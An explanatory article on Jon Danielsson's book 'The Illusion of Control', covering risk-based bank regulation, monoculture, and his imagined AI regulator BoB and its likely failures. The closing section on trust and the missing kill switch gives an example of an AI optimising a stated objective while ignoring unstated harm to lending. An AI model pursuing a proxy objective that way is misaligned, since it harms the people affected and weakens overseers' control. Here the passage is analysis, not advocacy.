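# Artificial intelligence in Jon Danielsson's "The Illusion of Control"

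## The book and the place of AI in it

*The Illusion of Control* is a book about financial regulation by the Icelandic economist Jon Danielsson. Yale University Press published it in 2022. Danielsson is Reader in Finance (a British rank just below professor) at the London School of Economics and directs its Systemic Risk Centre, which studies how financial systems break down. He tries to explain why crises keep returning, and argues that the rules governments wrote after the 2008 crisis have made the next one more likely. He writes for non-specialists, with many anecdotes, though Quinn (2023), in a review, thought policymakers were the true audience. One of the book's fourteen chapters is about artificial intelligence.

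### The argument and its order

Danielsson summarised his case in *The illusion of control* (2023), an article for an LSE magazine. It starts from Mark Carney's claim in 2017, when he was governor of the Bank of England, that the reforms of the past decade had "fixed the fault lines" behind the 2008 crisis. Danielsson disagrees, arguing that regulators have become much better at managing daily market fluctuations, but while concentrating on those they have underestimated endogenous risk, the danger that people inside the system create by reacting to one another. The title refers to the false sense of security that results.

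The chapter titles of Danielsson's *The Illusion of Control* (2022) show roughly how his argument develops. He opens with the danger itself, in "Riding the Tiger", "Systemic Risk" and "Groundhog Day", then turns to measurement in "The Risk Panopticon" and "The Myth of the Riskometer". "Riskometer" is his mocking name for a model that supposedly measures the true level of risk as a single number. The next three chapters are "Ideas Matter: Risk and Uncertainty", "Endogenous Risk" and "If You Can't Take the Risk, Change Riskometers". Chapters nine to eleven are mainly about regulation, under the titles "The Goldilocks Challenge", "The Risk Theater" and "The Uniformity, Efficiency, and Stability Trilemma". AI does not appear until chapter twelve, "All about BoB: Robots and the Future of Risk", which is followed by "The Path Not to Take" and "What to Do?".

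The book makes the case against measured risk and against making every bank behave alike before it introduces the robot. This order suggests that Danielsson treats AI as an extreme version of the regulation he has already criticised, and his other writing on AI supports this reading.

BoB is the Bank of England Bot. Danielsson had used the name, and most of the chapter's title, three years before the book. In an entry on his website, Models and Risk, dated 29 April 2019 and headed "All about BoB — The Bank of England Bot", he invites readers to imagine an AI engine that protects them from "the evils of the financial system". *Artificial intelligence as a central banker*, a column he and his co-authors published on the economic policy site VoxEU in March 2020, gives a fuller account. In it, BoB gathers information, forecasts, supervises banks and advises human officials who have hours or days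 to respond to a crisis. Danielsson and his co-authors expected cost savings to overcome most objections to such a system. They also expected it to impose one view of risk on the whole market, which is the same worry about uniformity. These details come from the column, and the book reuses the character.

Danielsson gave AI little prominence when he presented the book in public. Neither the LSE article nor the publisher's description mentions it. His slides for an April 2023 talk on *The Illusion of Control* have no section on AI, though they cover other technologies, such as central bank digital currencies. AI is therefore not the book's main subject, and the material on banking is more than an introduction to it. Danielsson put the general argument first in his own account of the book, and the AI chapter depends on that argument.

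### Systemic risk and the two kinds of regulation

Systemic risk is the risk that the financial system as a whole stops working and damages the wider economy. Danielsson dates the first modern case to 1763. Mike Jakeman retells it in *Why economies crash*, a review for strategy+business. An Amsterdam banker, Leendert Pieter de Neufville, had lent heavily to Prussia during the Seven Years War, with huge stocks of wheat and oats as security. When the war ended, food production recovered and prices plunged. His creditors became alarmed, and because he had no cash to repay them, he had to sell the stocks, which pushed prices down further. His bank failed, and the trouble soon spread to Hamburg and Berlin. In the book, Danielsson blames shadow banking (lending outside the regular banks) and financial instruments that concealed risk and helped it spread.

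The main journal paper behind Danielsson's views on AI is *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2021), which he wrote with Robert Macrae, a colleague at the Systemic Risk Centre, and Andreas Uthemann, who also works at the Bank of Canada. A loss can be enormous without being systemic. The US stock market fell by about 23 per cent on 19 October 1987, which wiped out some $600 billion, but the paper points out that the crash had practically no impact on the real economy.

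Microprudential regulation consists of rules and supervision aimed at the day-to-day safety and conduct of individual financial institutions. Its rules can be as minor as standards for the print size in documents that banks give to unsophisticated clients, an example that Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2019) mention in the working-paper version of *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*. Rules against fraud, or against large daily losses on a single position, are also microprudential. Macroprudential regulation is policy aimed at the stability of the whole financial system over years and decades. For example, a macroprudential authority might make all banks fund more of their lending with shareholders' money during a credit boom, so that they can absorb the losses when the boom ends.

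Keeping individual firms safe does not guarantee a stable financial system, and can even undermine it. Danielsson and colleagues give the example of a bank that hoards cash in a panic. The bank is protecting itself, and its microprudential supervisor will approve, but if all banks do this at once, nobody can borrow and there is a credit crunch. Danielsson and colleagues also apply the micro and macro labels to the private sector, so that a bank's routine risk management counts as micro and an insurer's concern with its solvency decades ahead counts as macro.

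Nearly everything Danielsson says about AI depends on this division. He expects AI to do well at micro tasks and to struggle with macro ones, in large part because macro tasks offer fewer examples to learn from. The working paper has a rough scale of how often things go wrong. Abuse of clients happens daily. Large bank losses come about ten times a century, failures of large banks five times, banking crises within a country two or three times, and global systemic crises once or twice. The three authors presented the scale in a May 2019 talk, also titled *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, and labelled the frequent end "Easy for BoB" and the rare end "Impossible for BoB".

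The figure Danielsson repeats most is that a typical member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, has a systemic crisis about one year in 43. He credits it to two economists, Laeven and Valencia, who maintain a database of crises for the International Monetary Fund, although Jakeman writes that Danielsson calculated it himself. Danielsson cites their 2012 work in the LSE article and their 2018 work in the papers. The working paper gives the figure as one crisis every 43 years, and the journal version gives it as one year of crisis out of 43. These differ because a crisis can last for several years, but on either reading a supervisor may go through a whole career and see one crisis or none, and a country's own modern records will contain one or two cases for a learning program to use.

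Pooling countries would enlarge the sample of crises, but it would teach a program less than the count implies, because crises cluster. The OECD's 38 members would together have nearly one crisis a year at that rate, but the 2008 crisis hit many countries at once and would be counted many times. Danielsson's other answer is that each crisis is to a considerable extent unique, so even a complete record of past crises would miss the weakness that matters next. His argument depends mostly on this second answer, which is also harder to define precisely.

 

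Danielsson and colleagues concede that economists understand the theory of bank runs, fire sales and similar spirals well. The concrete form changes from one crisis to the next, depending on the markets and politics of the day. It is therefore unclear how much a machine could do with the general theory alone, and the 43-year figure does not settle the question.

### What Danielsson means by AI

The journal paper defines AI most exactly, as a computer algorithm that makes decisions people would otherwise make. Its designers give it an objective, and it steers some process towards that objective. The authors take this "rational agent" approach from a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig.

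Such a program needs a representation of its surroundings, the rules it must follow, and an objective precise enough to compare outcomes. The representation can come from human experts or from machine learning, in which an algorithm infers statistical patterns from data. Most applications use reinforcement learning to find good actions. The program tries actions, records how well each one meets the objective, and gradually favours those that have worked in similar situations. In this usage, a model that only forecasts a bank's losses is machine learning, and it becomes part of an AI when a program acts on the forecast.

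Danielsson's main example of successful AI is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself and surpassed every human player in less than 48 hours. Go is ideal for this method because both players see the whole board, the legal moves never change, and nobody disputes what counts as winning. Danielsson expects AI to perform worse the further a task departs from those conditions, and finance departs from all of them.

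In the 2019 talk, Danielsson and colleagues sketched how this would apply to supervision. The AI would take the patterns that machine learning has found, the rulebook, and the supervisor's channel to the banks, and work out how best to meet the supervisor's objectives. It would then either suggest decisions or make them. The difference is important because an official can overrule a suggestion.

All of this predates ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI used to bring language models to the general public on 30 November 2022. Yale University Press published *The Illusion of Control* as an e-book on 28 June 2022 and in hardback on 23 August. A language model learns broad knowledge from text and takes instructions in ordinary words, whereas the program in Danielsson's definition starts from a formal objective. He and his co-authors were thinking of systems like AlphaZero when they said in 2019 that AI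 could not carry experience from one domain to another.

Some of their statements were out of date before the book appeared. In the 2019 working paper, they wrote that learning algorithms did not come close to human performance at poker, where players cannot see each other's cards. In the journal version two years later, they cited poker as a success. The definition has held up better than the list of things AI cannot do, since a language model given a goal and the power to act still fits it.

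### Reception

Reviewers praised the book. The economic historian Barry Eichengreen called it "exceptionally provocative and original" in a Foreign Affairs review excerpted in The Capital Spectator's *Book Bits* (2022). Martin Wolf put it on the Financial Times list of the best economics books of 2022, as the Systemic Risk Centre announced. Wolf's entry, which the publisher reprints in its promotional copy for Danielsson's *The Illusion of Control*, lists five recommendations from the book. The last is for a diverse financial system, and none concerns AI.

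The longer reviews by Quinn, by Jakeman, and by Al Obaidi (2023) for the Society of Professional Economists do not discuss the AI chapter either. This omission is a little surprising from Quinn and Al Obaidi, who were writing months after ChatGPT had made AI a subject of general conversation. As a result, the chapter has had much less public scrutiny than the rest of the book.

Jakeman and Quinn each made a criticism that still bears indirectly on the book's treatment of AI. Jakeman found the account of risk measurement the most persuasive part of the book, but was surprised that Danielsson could then be so confident in his remedy, a more diverse financial system, because it would require an enormous change in how people think about risk. Quinn wanted a fuller discussion of incentives. He wrote that Danielsson assumes banks will always want more risk than regulators allow, but most modern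 banks are limited liability companies, whose owners can lose no more than they put in, and bankers have behaved very differently under other arrangements. In some of those periods there were very few systemic crises. The objection matters for BoB because Danielsson opposes an AI regulator partly on the grounds that banks would search its rules for gaps, and how hard they would search depends on what their owners stand to lose.

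## Why control by measured risk makes finance more fragile

Danielsson starts from the fact that nobody can observe financial risk directly. A risk manager can only estimate how large future losses might be by applying a statistical model to past prices. Danielsson calls the riskometer a myth because the many available models disagree and, as he writes in a 2022 summary of the book, there is no way to tell in advance which is the most accurate.

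### What the models measure

A common measure of risk is value-at-risk, or VaR, the loss a position should exceed on only a stated share of days. If the 1 per cent daily VaR is €15, the position should lose more than €15 on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three times a year. VaR does not measure how far the losses on those days will exceed €15.

The standard models do not reliably perform even this modest task. In *The Emperor has no Clothes*, Danielsson (2000) reported a test on daily prices of shares, bonds, currencies and commodities, with about 2,500 forecasts for each series during the 1990s. He divided the number of days on which losses exceeded the forecast by the expected number, so a good model scores close to 1. One popular model scored from 0.37 to 2.18, depending on the asset. The test used single assets, whose risk is easier to forecast than that of a whole bank.

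Crisis losses occur on far fewer than one day in a hundred, and nearly all the prices that go into a model come from ordinary days. To estimate a loss that occurs once in decades, the modeller has to assume how the pattern of ordinary days extends to extreme ones, and the estimate depends largely on that assumption.

In one example, the Swiss National Bank had been intervening to hold the euro at 1.20 francs, and daily movements had almost vanished. On 15 January 2015 it stopped, and the euro fell from 1.201 francs to 1.028 in a day. *What the Swiss FX shock says about risk models* (Danielsson, 2015) applied six standard methods of estimating risk to the exchange rates of the preceding 1,000 days. For a position of €1,000, the data appendix on Models and Risk gives a 1 per cent VaR of between €1.59 and €14.04 for the day of the announcement. The actual loss was about €144. Two business days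 later, the same methods gave figures between €14.90 and €218.01.

Danielsson thinks the forecasts were too low before the event and far too high after it. The peg had suppressed the movements that the models use as input. The models then treated the jump as if it might recur, even though the gap between the official rate and the market rate had closed. One method, extreme value theory, did fairly well, implying such a move about once a century. Two others gave a probability too small to calculate. A currency peg is a hard case for any model based on prices. But someone who knew how costly the interventions had become could have given some weight to the possibility that the bank would abandon them, and the models could not include that knowledge.

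### What happens when rules depend on the number

These models treat risk as exogenous, meaning that it reaches the financial system from outside and people's reactions do not change it. The weather is exogenous because a forecast of rain does not make it rain. Endogenous risk arises inside the system. If a forecast of trouble leads banks to sell, their selling moves prices and changes the risk that was forecast. Treating risk as exogenous does little harm while market participants are so varied that their trades roughly cancel out, but it fails when many of them act on the same forecast.

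Regulation gives them a reason to do so. Under Basel 2, the international agreement on bank capital in force before the 2008 crisis, a bank with riskier assets had to hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. In a 2023 talk, Danielsson compared this approach to a thermostat that keeps an office at 21 degrees. The authorities measure risk, then ask for more capital if it is too high and less if the economy needs to grow. Banks were also extending the idea to pay. Danielsson's column *The myth of the riskometer* (2009) discusses a plan by the Swiss bank UBS to link executives' bonuses to profits adjusted for risk. He objected that the people who understand a model best are best placed to manipulate it.

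Danielsson uses a version of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that any statistical relationship will break down once policymakers rely on it. His corollary is that a risk model breaks down when people use it for its intended purpose. A bank that wants more profit within a fixed risk limit will cut the kinds of risk that the model captures and add the kinds it misses.

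VaR makes it easy for a bank to take large risks that barely raise its measured risk. Suppose a bank sells insurance against an event with a one in 500 chance of happening on any day. On average, it collects a premium on 499 days out of 500 and takes a huge loss on the other. A 1 per cent VaR ignores the size of losses that rare, so the contract brings in income and adds almost nothing to measured risk.

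Danielsson's 2009 column quotes Philipp Hildebrand of the Swiss National Bank, who observed that the two large Swiss banks were among the world's best-capitalised large banks by risk-based measures but among the worst by simple leverage, which compares capital with total assets. A bank full of safe government bonds would show the same gap, so the gap does not prove manipulation. But the crisis exposed weaknesses at several banks that had looked well capitalised.

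### From calm to forced sales

The American economist Hyman Minsky held that "stability is destabilising". When people see less risk than they have come to expect, they borrow more and lend more freely, and the extra debt makes the eventual crisis worse. A limit based on measured risk builds this tendency into the rules, because it allows more borrowing and lending when measured risk is low.

The following numbers are only an illustration. A bank has capital of 10 and must obey this rule:

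position × daily volatility × 2.33 ≤ capital

Volatility is the standard deviation of daily price changes. The figure of 2.33 comes from assuming that price changes follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, in which a loss exceeds 2.33 standard deviations on one day in a hundred. At a volatility of 1 per cent, the bank may hold a position of 429. If markets calm down and volatility falls to 0.5 per cent, it may hold 858 with no new capital. At 2 per cent, it may hold only 215. A jump from 0.5 to 2 per cent therefore forces a bank at its limit to sell 75 per cent of its position.

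That calculation leaves out any loss on the day of the shock. If prices also fall by 0.5 per cent, the bank loses 4.3 of its 10 in capital and has to sell about 86 per cent of its holdings.

One bank could probably find buyers. Ten banks that use the same model must together sell about 6,440, and none of them can buy. Their sales push prices down and volatility up, which tightens the limit again. Suppose instead that the ten use different models. Three react as above, four rely on long averages that hardly move, and three have spare room under their limits. Forced sales then come to about 1,930, and some of the banks could buy.

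The Swiss figures suggest that such differences between models can be very large. Under historical simulation, which takes the loss from a ranking of past days, VaR rose by only 6 per cent after the shock, so a bank that wanted to keep its VaR constant would have cut its position by about 6 per cent. Under a method that gives most weight to recent days, it would have cut its position by 98 per cent. These differences make the riskometer hopeless as a measuring device, but they are quite useful for stability, provided that banks are free to use different models.

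Danielsson calls the opposite condition monoculture, in which institutions use such similar models and methods that one shock affects them all in the same way. It produces procyclicality, the tendency of rules or behaviour to enlarge both booms and busts. His main early example is the Russian crisis of 1998, when volatility for some assets rose from 16 to 40. Under the rule above, that rise alone would require a cut of 60 per cent. Many institutions breached their limits and moved to safer assets at the same time.

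Monoculture can also arise without regulation. Before the stock market crash of 1987, many investors had adopted "portfolio insurance", a strategy of trading futures to limit losses as prices fell. During the crash, they all tried to make the same trades at once, and the futures market stopped working properly. Danielsson acknowledged in 2000 that regulation had played no direct role in that crash. He also acknowledged that banks at the time used their own models, so nobody yet knew whether the rules made crises worse.

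### Evidence that calm comes before crises

The best evidence for the Minsky part of the argument comes from *Learning from History*, in which Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018) collected stock market data for 60 countries, starting in 1800 for Britain and the United States and ending in 2010. They calculated each year's volatility from twelve monthly returns. To approximate what people expected, they estimated a slow-moving trend from data available up to that year, then treated volatility above and below the trend as separate variables. They tested whether each variable's average over the previous five years predicted the start of a banking crisis, using a list of 259 crises and controlling for national income, inflation, public debt and political institutions.

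With the controls included, the level of volatility did not predict crises, but unusually low volatility did. A 1 per cent fall in volatility below its trend went with a 1.01 per cent rise in the probability of a crisis. The effect was weaker in averages over one year (0.64 per cent) or ten (0.84 per cent). Their explanation is that calm takes a few years to change expectations, and that people eventually stop finding it unusual.

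They also measured how well low volatility predicts crises, and it scored 76 per cent on a scale where 50 per cent is a coin toss and 100 per cent is perfect foresight. An earlier study by Schularick and Taylor had reached 72 per cent with credit growth. On that study's sample and crisis list, low volatility scored 80 per cent, and the two measures together scored 85 per cent. In more recent data, covering lending in 37 countries and financial firms' leverage in 31, both rose after long calm periods, which supports the intermediate steps. In a companion note, *Low risk as a predictor of financial crises*, Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018) point out that high volatility is a consequence of a crisis, so by the time it peaks it is too late to react.

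The three economists found no such relationship for the years 1800 to 1913, or for 24 OECD countries from 1967 to 2006 with either of two lists of crises. They attribute the second result to the sample having too few crises. More importantly for the book, they did not compare countries that had risk-based rules with countries that did not. Their results support the claim that calm encourages risk-taking, but the further claim that regulation makes this worse rests on theory and on cases such as 1998.

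Danielsson (2022), in *Perceived and actual risk*, illustrates the same idea with a picture of a price bubble. As prices rise smoothly, perceived risk (the model's estimate) falls while actual risk grows. When the bubble bursts, perceived risk jumps just as actual risk falls. The picture has to be hypothetical because, by his own account, nobody can measure actual risk.

Danielsson's favourite real example is the Composite Indicator of Systemic Stress (CISS), a European Central Bank index that runs from 0 to 1. In *The ECB Systemic Risk Indicator* (2017), he noted that it stood at 0.0818 in June 2007, when he says the crisis began. It reached 0.7091 in September 2008, when Lehman Brothers failed, and 0.8391 in December, after the worst was over. He compared this to a gauge that shows the greatest danger of a dam bursting after the dam has burst.

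This criticism is a little unfair to the index, which, as Danielsson concedes, was not designed to predict crises. Kremer, Lo Duca and Holló introduced it in *CISS* as a measure of "contemporaneous stress", and it served that purpose, since stress was in fact low in June 2007 and extreme at the end of 2008. Danielsson also complained that the ECB published four digits with no margin of error. *CISS of death* (Chavleishvili and Kremer, 2025) has since proposed a statistical test of whether a reading differs from a state of no systemic stress.

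The European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body, recommended using the index to help decide whether banks should keep or release the extra capital they build up in good times. Danielsson calls this procyclical. But that capital is meant to be released when stress is high, so his objection applies only if officials treat a low reading as permission to let capital fall.

### The thousandth day

In the numerical example, a bank sells because a rule forces it to, but Danielsson also has an explanation for mass selling that needs no rule. In *The One-in-a-Thousand-Day Problem*, Danielsson (2024) argues that a bank maximises profit on condition that it does not go bankrupt, a criterion he takes from a 1952 paper by Roy. On perhaps 999 days in a thousand, bankruptcy is remote, so the bank pursues profit by borrowing and lending. On the thousandth, it will accept large losses to survive, so it hoards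 cash, sells what it can and cancels credit lines. These actions cause most of the damage to the wider economy.

The figure of one day in a thousand is only rough. If a crisis happens once every 43 years, it implies that each crisis has about sixteen acute days. But both kinds of behaviour follow from the same aim, so a model fitted to the other 999 days contains no information about behaviour on the crisis day. A senior decision-maker from 2008 told Danielsson, "We used the models until we didn't".

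Speed matters on such a day because the first to sell gets the best price. When the investment firm Archegos could not meet its lenders' demands for cash, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs acted almost immediately and mostly avoided losses. Nomura and Credit Suisse hesitated and lost about $2 billion and $5.5 billion respectively. The episode showed why a bank would rather not wait for the others, though it did not cause a systemic crisis.

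This explanation complicates the case against regulation, because if banks sell to survive, they will do so whatever model they use. Danielsson accepts that no rule can remove the survival instinct, but argues that uniform rules make it more dangerous. Banks that have followed the same rules see the same threat at the same moment, and the rules do not permit them to buy when prices collapse. Only the central bank can then stop the fall, by supplying cash.

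### The trilemma and the remedy

Danielsson describes the regulator's problem as a trilemma, in which a financial system cannot be uniform, efficient and stable all at once. Uniform rules with light capital requirements allow cheap lending but leave everyone exposed to the same shock. Regulators can make a uniform system safer by requiring larger buffers, but these cost the economy more as they grow. The third option is to give up uniformity. He thinks that most regulators since 2008 have chosen uniformity, in the name of a level playing field, and that an AI regulator would be a stronger form of the same control.

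In a 2024 talk at the International Monetary Fund, Danielsson proposed that authorities promote as much variety among financial firms as they can and set different rules for different kinds. They would remove barriers to new firms, especially those with new business models, and stop treating shadow banking as an enemy. If a shock then threatened one kind of institution, others could still buy. He also expects cheaper regulation and services that suit customers better.

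The proposal fits the theory well, but there is much less evidence for it than for the diagnosis. The low-volatility study does not test whether diverse systems have fewer crises. A new lender with a different business model may also react like the old ones because it depends on the same short-term funding. Danielsson blames shadow banking for the crisis of 1763, which suggests that a variety of institutions can hide risk as well as absorb it.

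Jakeman doubted that the remedy was feasible, and Danielsson's account of the obstacles lends him some support. Existing banks prefer the present rules because the high fixed cost of compliance keeps competitors out. Regulators are blamed for failures but get little credit for successes, and when everybody fails together, no individual looks responsible. These points explain well why the change has not happened, but they are not a plan for bringing it about. A regulator could still begin with small steps, such as lighter rules for small entrants.

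### Incentives and the post-2008 rules

Quinn's complaint that the book neglects limited liability finds some support in Danielsson's own research. In the period when low volatility did not predict crises, 1800 to 1913, almost all banks were partnerships. Danielsson and his co-authors give this as one possible reason, along with the small role of stock markets and the importance of farming. The data cannot separate these explanations. Crises also occurred in that period, so partnership did not eliminate them.

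Quinn's point adds to the mechanism more than it refutes it. Owners with more to lose would search less eagerly for risks that the model misses, but they could all still rely on the same model. Danielsson has since moved closer to Quinn's view. A March 2023 column listed on Models and Risk recommends attention to moral hazard, the temptation to take risks when someone else will bear the losses.

Defenders of the post-2008 rules argue that banks now have more capital and can survive larger losses. Mark Carney claimed that the reforms had fixed the fault lines, and Danielsson replies that Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse still failed in 2023. Those failures count against the supervision of individual banks but are weaker evidence about systemic risk. Danielsson wrote at the time that Silicon Valley Bank was unlikely to cause a crisis.

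Suppose the regulator in the numerical example doubles the requirement, so that capital of 10 must cover twice the measured loss. The bank may then hold 429 when volatility is 0.5 per cent and 107 when it is 2 per cent. The bank is safer, since a given fall in prices costs it half as much, and it has half as much to sell. But it must still sell 75 per cent of its position when volatility rises from the lower level to the higher.

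Adding a simple leverage cap to the original rule would reduce the forced selling that worries Danielsson. If the bank could never hold more than 30 times its capital, it would hold 300 in calm markets, and the same jump would force it to sell only 28 per cent. Danielsson wrote in 2009 that a leverage ratio is much harder to manipulate than risk-based capital. By 2022, however, he was listing leverage constraints among the one-size-fits-all rules he opposes.

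Danielsson's strongest claim, that a systemic crisis is now more likely than ever, is very hard to test. If a country has a one in 43 chance of a crisis each year, it has about a 70 per cent chance of going fifteen years without one. A long period without a crisis would therefore be weak evidence for Carney's view, and a single new crisis would not be much stronger evidence for Danielsson's.

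## The AI regulator: what it could do and how it would fail

BoB, the imagined Bank of England Bot, would start with routine compliance. Most of a supervisor's rulebook is in plain English, and Danielsson and his co-authors explained in a November 2017 VoxEU column how programmers could translate it into formal logic a computer could apply. The supervisor could then check its rules for contradictions, and a bank could connect its own software to check whether a planned transaction complies. Danielsson and colleagues said in a May 2019 talk that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority already had a machine-readable rulebook with a bot interface.

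Each bank would have its own AI, which would estimate risk from market prices and combine the estimates with records of the bank's positions and of the people who chose them. It could then set trading limits and even recommend whom to fire. BoB and the banks' programs would query each other automatically. Suppose a bank's program plans to buy €50 million of corporate bonds. It sends the plan and the bank's current positions to BoB, which applies the capital rule and replies within seconds. BoB also keeps the data, already labelled, for its next check. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) point out in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* that supervisors today rely on PDF reports, database dumps, periodic inspections and conversations. They would also let BoB ask the banks' programs hypothetical questions, such as how each would react to a fall in prices, and look for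 the level of stress at which many would sell at once.

Danielsson expects BoB to do well at microprudential work partly because examples are plentiful, but also because the work divides into small problems. If BoB controls each part properly, it controls the whole. Frequent reporting would also soon reveal its mistakes. In a November 2023 keynote to the European Systemic Risk Board, Danielsson rated the tasks of financial authorities by how well they suit AI. These are some of his ratings, which are judgements and not measurements:

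| Task | Data | How far the rules can change | Objectives | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, compliance, consumer protection | Ample | Very little | Clear | Small |
| Microprudential risk management | Ample | Very little | Mostly clear | Moderate |
| Failure of a small bank | Limited | Partly | Clear | Moderate |
| Failure of a large bank, severe market turmoil | Rare | Completely | Complex | Severe |
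| Global systemic crisis | Very rare or none | Completely | Complex and conflicting | Very severe |

Governments can change the rules completely in a crisis by amending or suspending the law to save the financial system. The AI's rulebook, written in computer logic, would then be a poor guide, even though it is useful on ordinary days.

The AI regulator has also been called "robocop", but there is no good reason to credit Danielsson with the label. His chapter title has "Robots", and his papers and columns on the subject have "BoB" and "macro AI". Quinn, Jakeman and Al Obaidi do not use "robocop" in their reviews either. The nearest term is "robo-regulators", which Danielsson used in *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes a Central Banker*, a July 2023 column, for machines that enforce routine rules. He did not mean the term as a warning, since he called such enforcement an ideal use of AI.

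The authorities would be tempted to give BoB more to do. In an October 2025 post on Models and Risk, Danielsson wrote that supervisors commonly believe things go wrong because they lack resources, information and power. BoB would seem to supply all three. Danielsson expects it to fail in four ways once it is responsible for the stability of the whole system.

### Procyclicality through monoculture

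BoB would look for the best available way to measure risk and would favour banks that used it. The banks' own programs would all maximise profit under similar constraints. In the 2020 VoxEU column, Danielsson and his co-authors reason that better solutions are closer to the optimum and therefore to one another. Cost also tends to make the programs more alike, since only a handful of firms can afford to build the most capable models. In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, Danielsson (2026) expects most authorities to end up using the same few models as the banks. He names the Bank of Korea, which runs its own platform on a domestic model, as the exception.

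In good times, the accuracy of their programs would encourage banks to take more risk. After a shock that no program predicted, the programs would all revise their estimates the same way and sell together, as banks under uniform rules do. BoB is supposed to detect dangers that no single bank can see, but if it uses the same model as the banks, it will miss the same dangers they do. It may even treat the banks' agreement as confirmation.

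Danielsson and colleagues cite August 2007, when the algorithms of several investment funds unexpectedly sold at the same time and drove down the prices of some assets. They describe the algorithms as AI-based, but in his 2026 slides Danielsson says only that the funds were running the same strategies, which seems the safer description. The episode shows that automated traders can form a monoculture, but it doesn't show that more capable AI would make one more likely.

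The argument about the optimum holds only if one portfolio is best for everyone. A pension fund and a hedge fund have different aims and time horizons, so better programs could make their portfolios less alike. Danielsson and Uthemann reply that a shared view of risk can still lead such investors to similar decisions. That makes the small number of suppliers more worrying than good optimisation itself.

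### Lower volatility, fatter tails

Danielsson and his co-authors have predicted since 2017 that AI will reduce volatility and fatten the tails, making ordinary days calmer and extreme losses more likely. Danielsson and Uthemann describe how this could happen. If the banks' programs classify a shock as harmless, they hold their assets or buy more, which absorbs the shock. If they predict a crisis, each tries to sell before the others, and a crisis that once took days or weeks takes minutes or hours.

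An illustration with invented numbers shows how misleading the average can be. In market A, daily returns have a standard deviation of 1 per cent and follow the normal distribution. In market B, the standard deviation is 0.5 per cent on 999 days, around an average of zero, and on the thousandth day prices fall by 20 per cent. The overall variance in B, in squared percentage points, is:

0.999 × 0.5² + 0.001 × 20² − 0.02² ≈ 0.65

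The last term adjusts for the average return of −0.02 per cent. The square root is about 0.8 per cent, so B is less volatile than A even with the crash included. The difference is clearer still in the 1 per cent value-at-risk, which is about 1.2 per cent of the position in B and 2.3 per cent in A. Yet a fall of 20 per cent happens about every four years in B and would practically never happen in A.

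An official who looked only at the 999 days would measure a volatility of 0.5 per cent and might conclude that AI had made the market safer. Danielsson and Uthemann fear this because central banks' monitoring concentrates on what is most visible. The prediction is also difficult to test, since we would expect calm markets whether Danielsson is right or AI really is stabilising. The 2019 talk's charts of calmer returns and rarer, larger falls run to 2030, so they illustrate the idea but are not evidence for it. Some officials share part of the concern. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has said that AI "could amplify volatility" when something tests the resilience of markets, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*.

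### Unknown-unknowns

An unknown-unknown is a danger nobody has thought of, so there are no data on it and nobody has prepared for it. BoB could train on past events and simulations, but the people who write a simulation can only include dangers they have imagined. Danielsson thinks the worst unknown-unknowns tend to form where one supervisor's responsibility ends and another's begins.

In their 2019 working paper, Danielsson and his colleagues traced such a chain behind the 2008 crisis. Lenders regulated by individual US states made subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit. Federally regulated investment banks in New York bought the loans, and an insurer regulated by New York State insured them through a London subsidiary. Municipalities across Europe bought the resulting securities. The weak point was a guarantee of ready cash attached to some of those securities.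 All the information existed, but nobody had put it together. Danielsson and his colleagues think that an AI trained on all the financial data from 1990 to 2007 would have learned nothing about the coming crisis.

Danielsson and colleagues argue that surprise matters more than the size of a loss, and they compare subprime mortgages with the 1987 crash. The whole subprime market was worth less than $1.2 trillion. If half the borrowers had defaulted and lenders had recovered half of what they were owed on those loans, the losses would have been under $300 billion, and actual losses were much smaller. The 1987 crash cost $600 billion and did little harm. Danielsson has given other figures for subprime losses, including less than $200 billion in an April 2023 talk on the book, but the comparison holds with any of them.

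The comparison of 1987 with 2008 is less convincing as an argument about surprise. Few people had prepared for share prices to fall so far in one day, so 1987 hardly counts as a known risk. A simpler explanation for the different outcomes is that the losses in 1987 fell mostly on shareholders, while those in 2008 threatened banks that had borrowed heavily and had to keep renewing their loans. A regulator could look for that kind of weakness without knowing which asset would fail.

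Danielsson and his co-authors also claimed more broadly in 2017 that AI "cannot reason about the future when it involves outcomes it has not seen", and in 2019 they extended the claim to any foreseeable AI. The claim no longer holds as a general statement about reasoning. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models proved the local smoothing conjecture in October 2026. The conjecture, which dates from 1991, concerns how sharply waves can focus, and nobody had written a proof that the models could have copied.

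Mathematics is nevertheless closer to Go than to banking. Its rules do not change, and a program can check every step of a proof, but nobody can check a warning about the next crisis that way. A more capable BoB would still have very few crises to learn from, and people would still change their behaviour in response to its decisions. Danielsson and Uthemann add that nobody can predict how future politicians, bank chiefs and central bank governors will act under stress. A current model could probably use the theory of bank runs to produce a good list of possible weaknesses, but it would have little evidence for deciding which mattered most.

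Danielsson has moved towards this narrower position. In 2017, he and his co-authors thought people were less likely than machines to miss an unknown danger. By 2020, they expected BoB to miss such dangers "just like its human counterparts". In the 2026 slides, he argues that AI has no inherent advantage even if it has all the data and literature, because crises start where supervisors are not looking.

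That argument does not show that BoB would fail to make crises rarer. If BoB found and repaired nine weaknesses out of ten, every remaining crisis would come from the tenth and would surprise everyone, but there would be fewer crises. In the 2023 talk, Danielsson answers that the system is infinitely complex, so risk can always emerge somewhere else. How much risk would emerge elsewhere is an empirical question he has not answered.

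His case for people is stronger on what they do after a surprise. The 2019 paper describes the crisis of 1914, when the approach of war brought down the global financial system and officials responded appropriately by combining experience from several fields. But it also describes the Great Depression, when the Federal Reserve worried about inflation and moral hazard while banks failed.

### Trust and the missing kill switch

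BoB needs an objective, and the people who write it will leave something out. In the 2019 paper's notation, officials tell the machine to minimise f(x), but the harm they care about is U(x, z) = f(x) + z, where z is something they forgot or could not spell out. Suppose f(x) is losses at banks and z is the damage from a collapse in lending. With invented numbers, BoB would prefer a policy with f = 2 and z = 50 to one with f = 5 and z = 1, although the total harm is 52 instead of 6. A human official would notice the damage to lending and change course.

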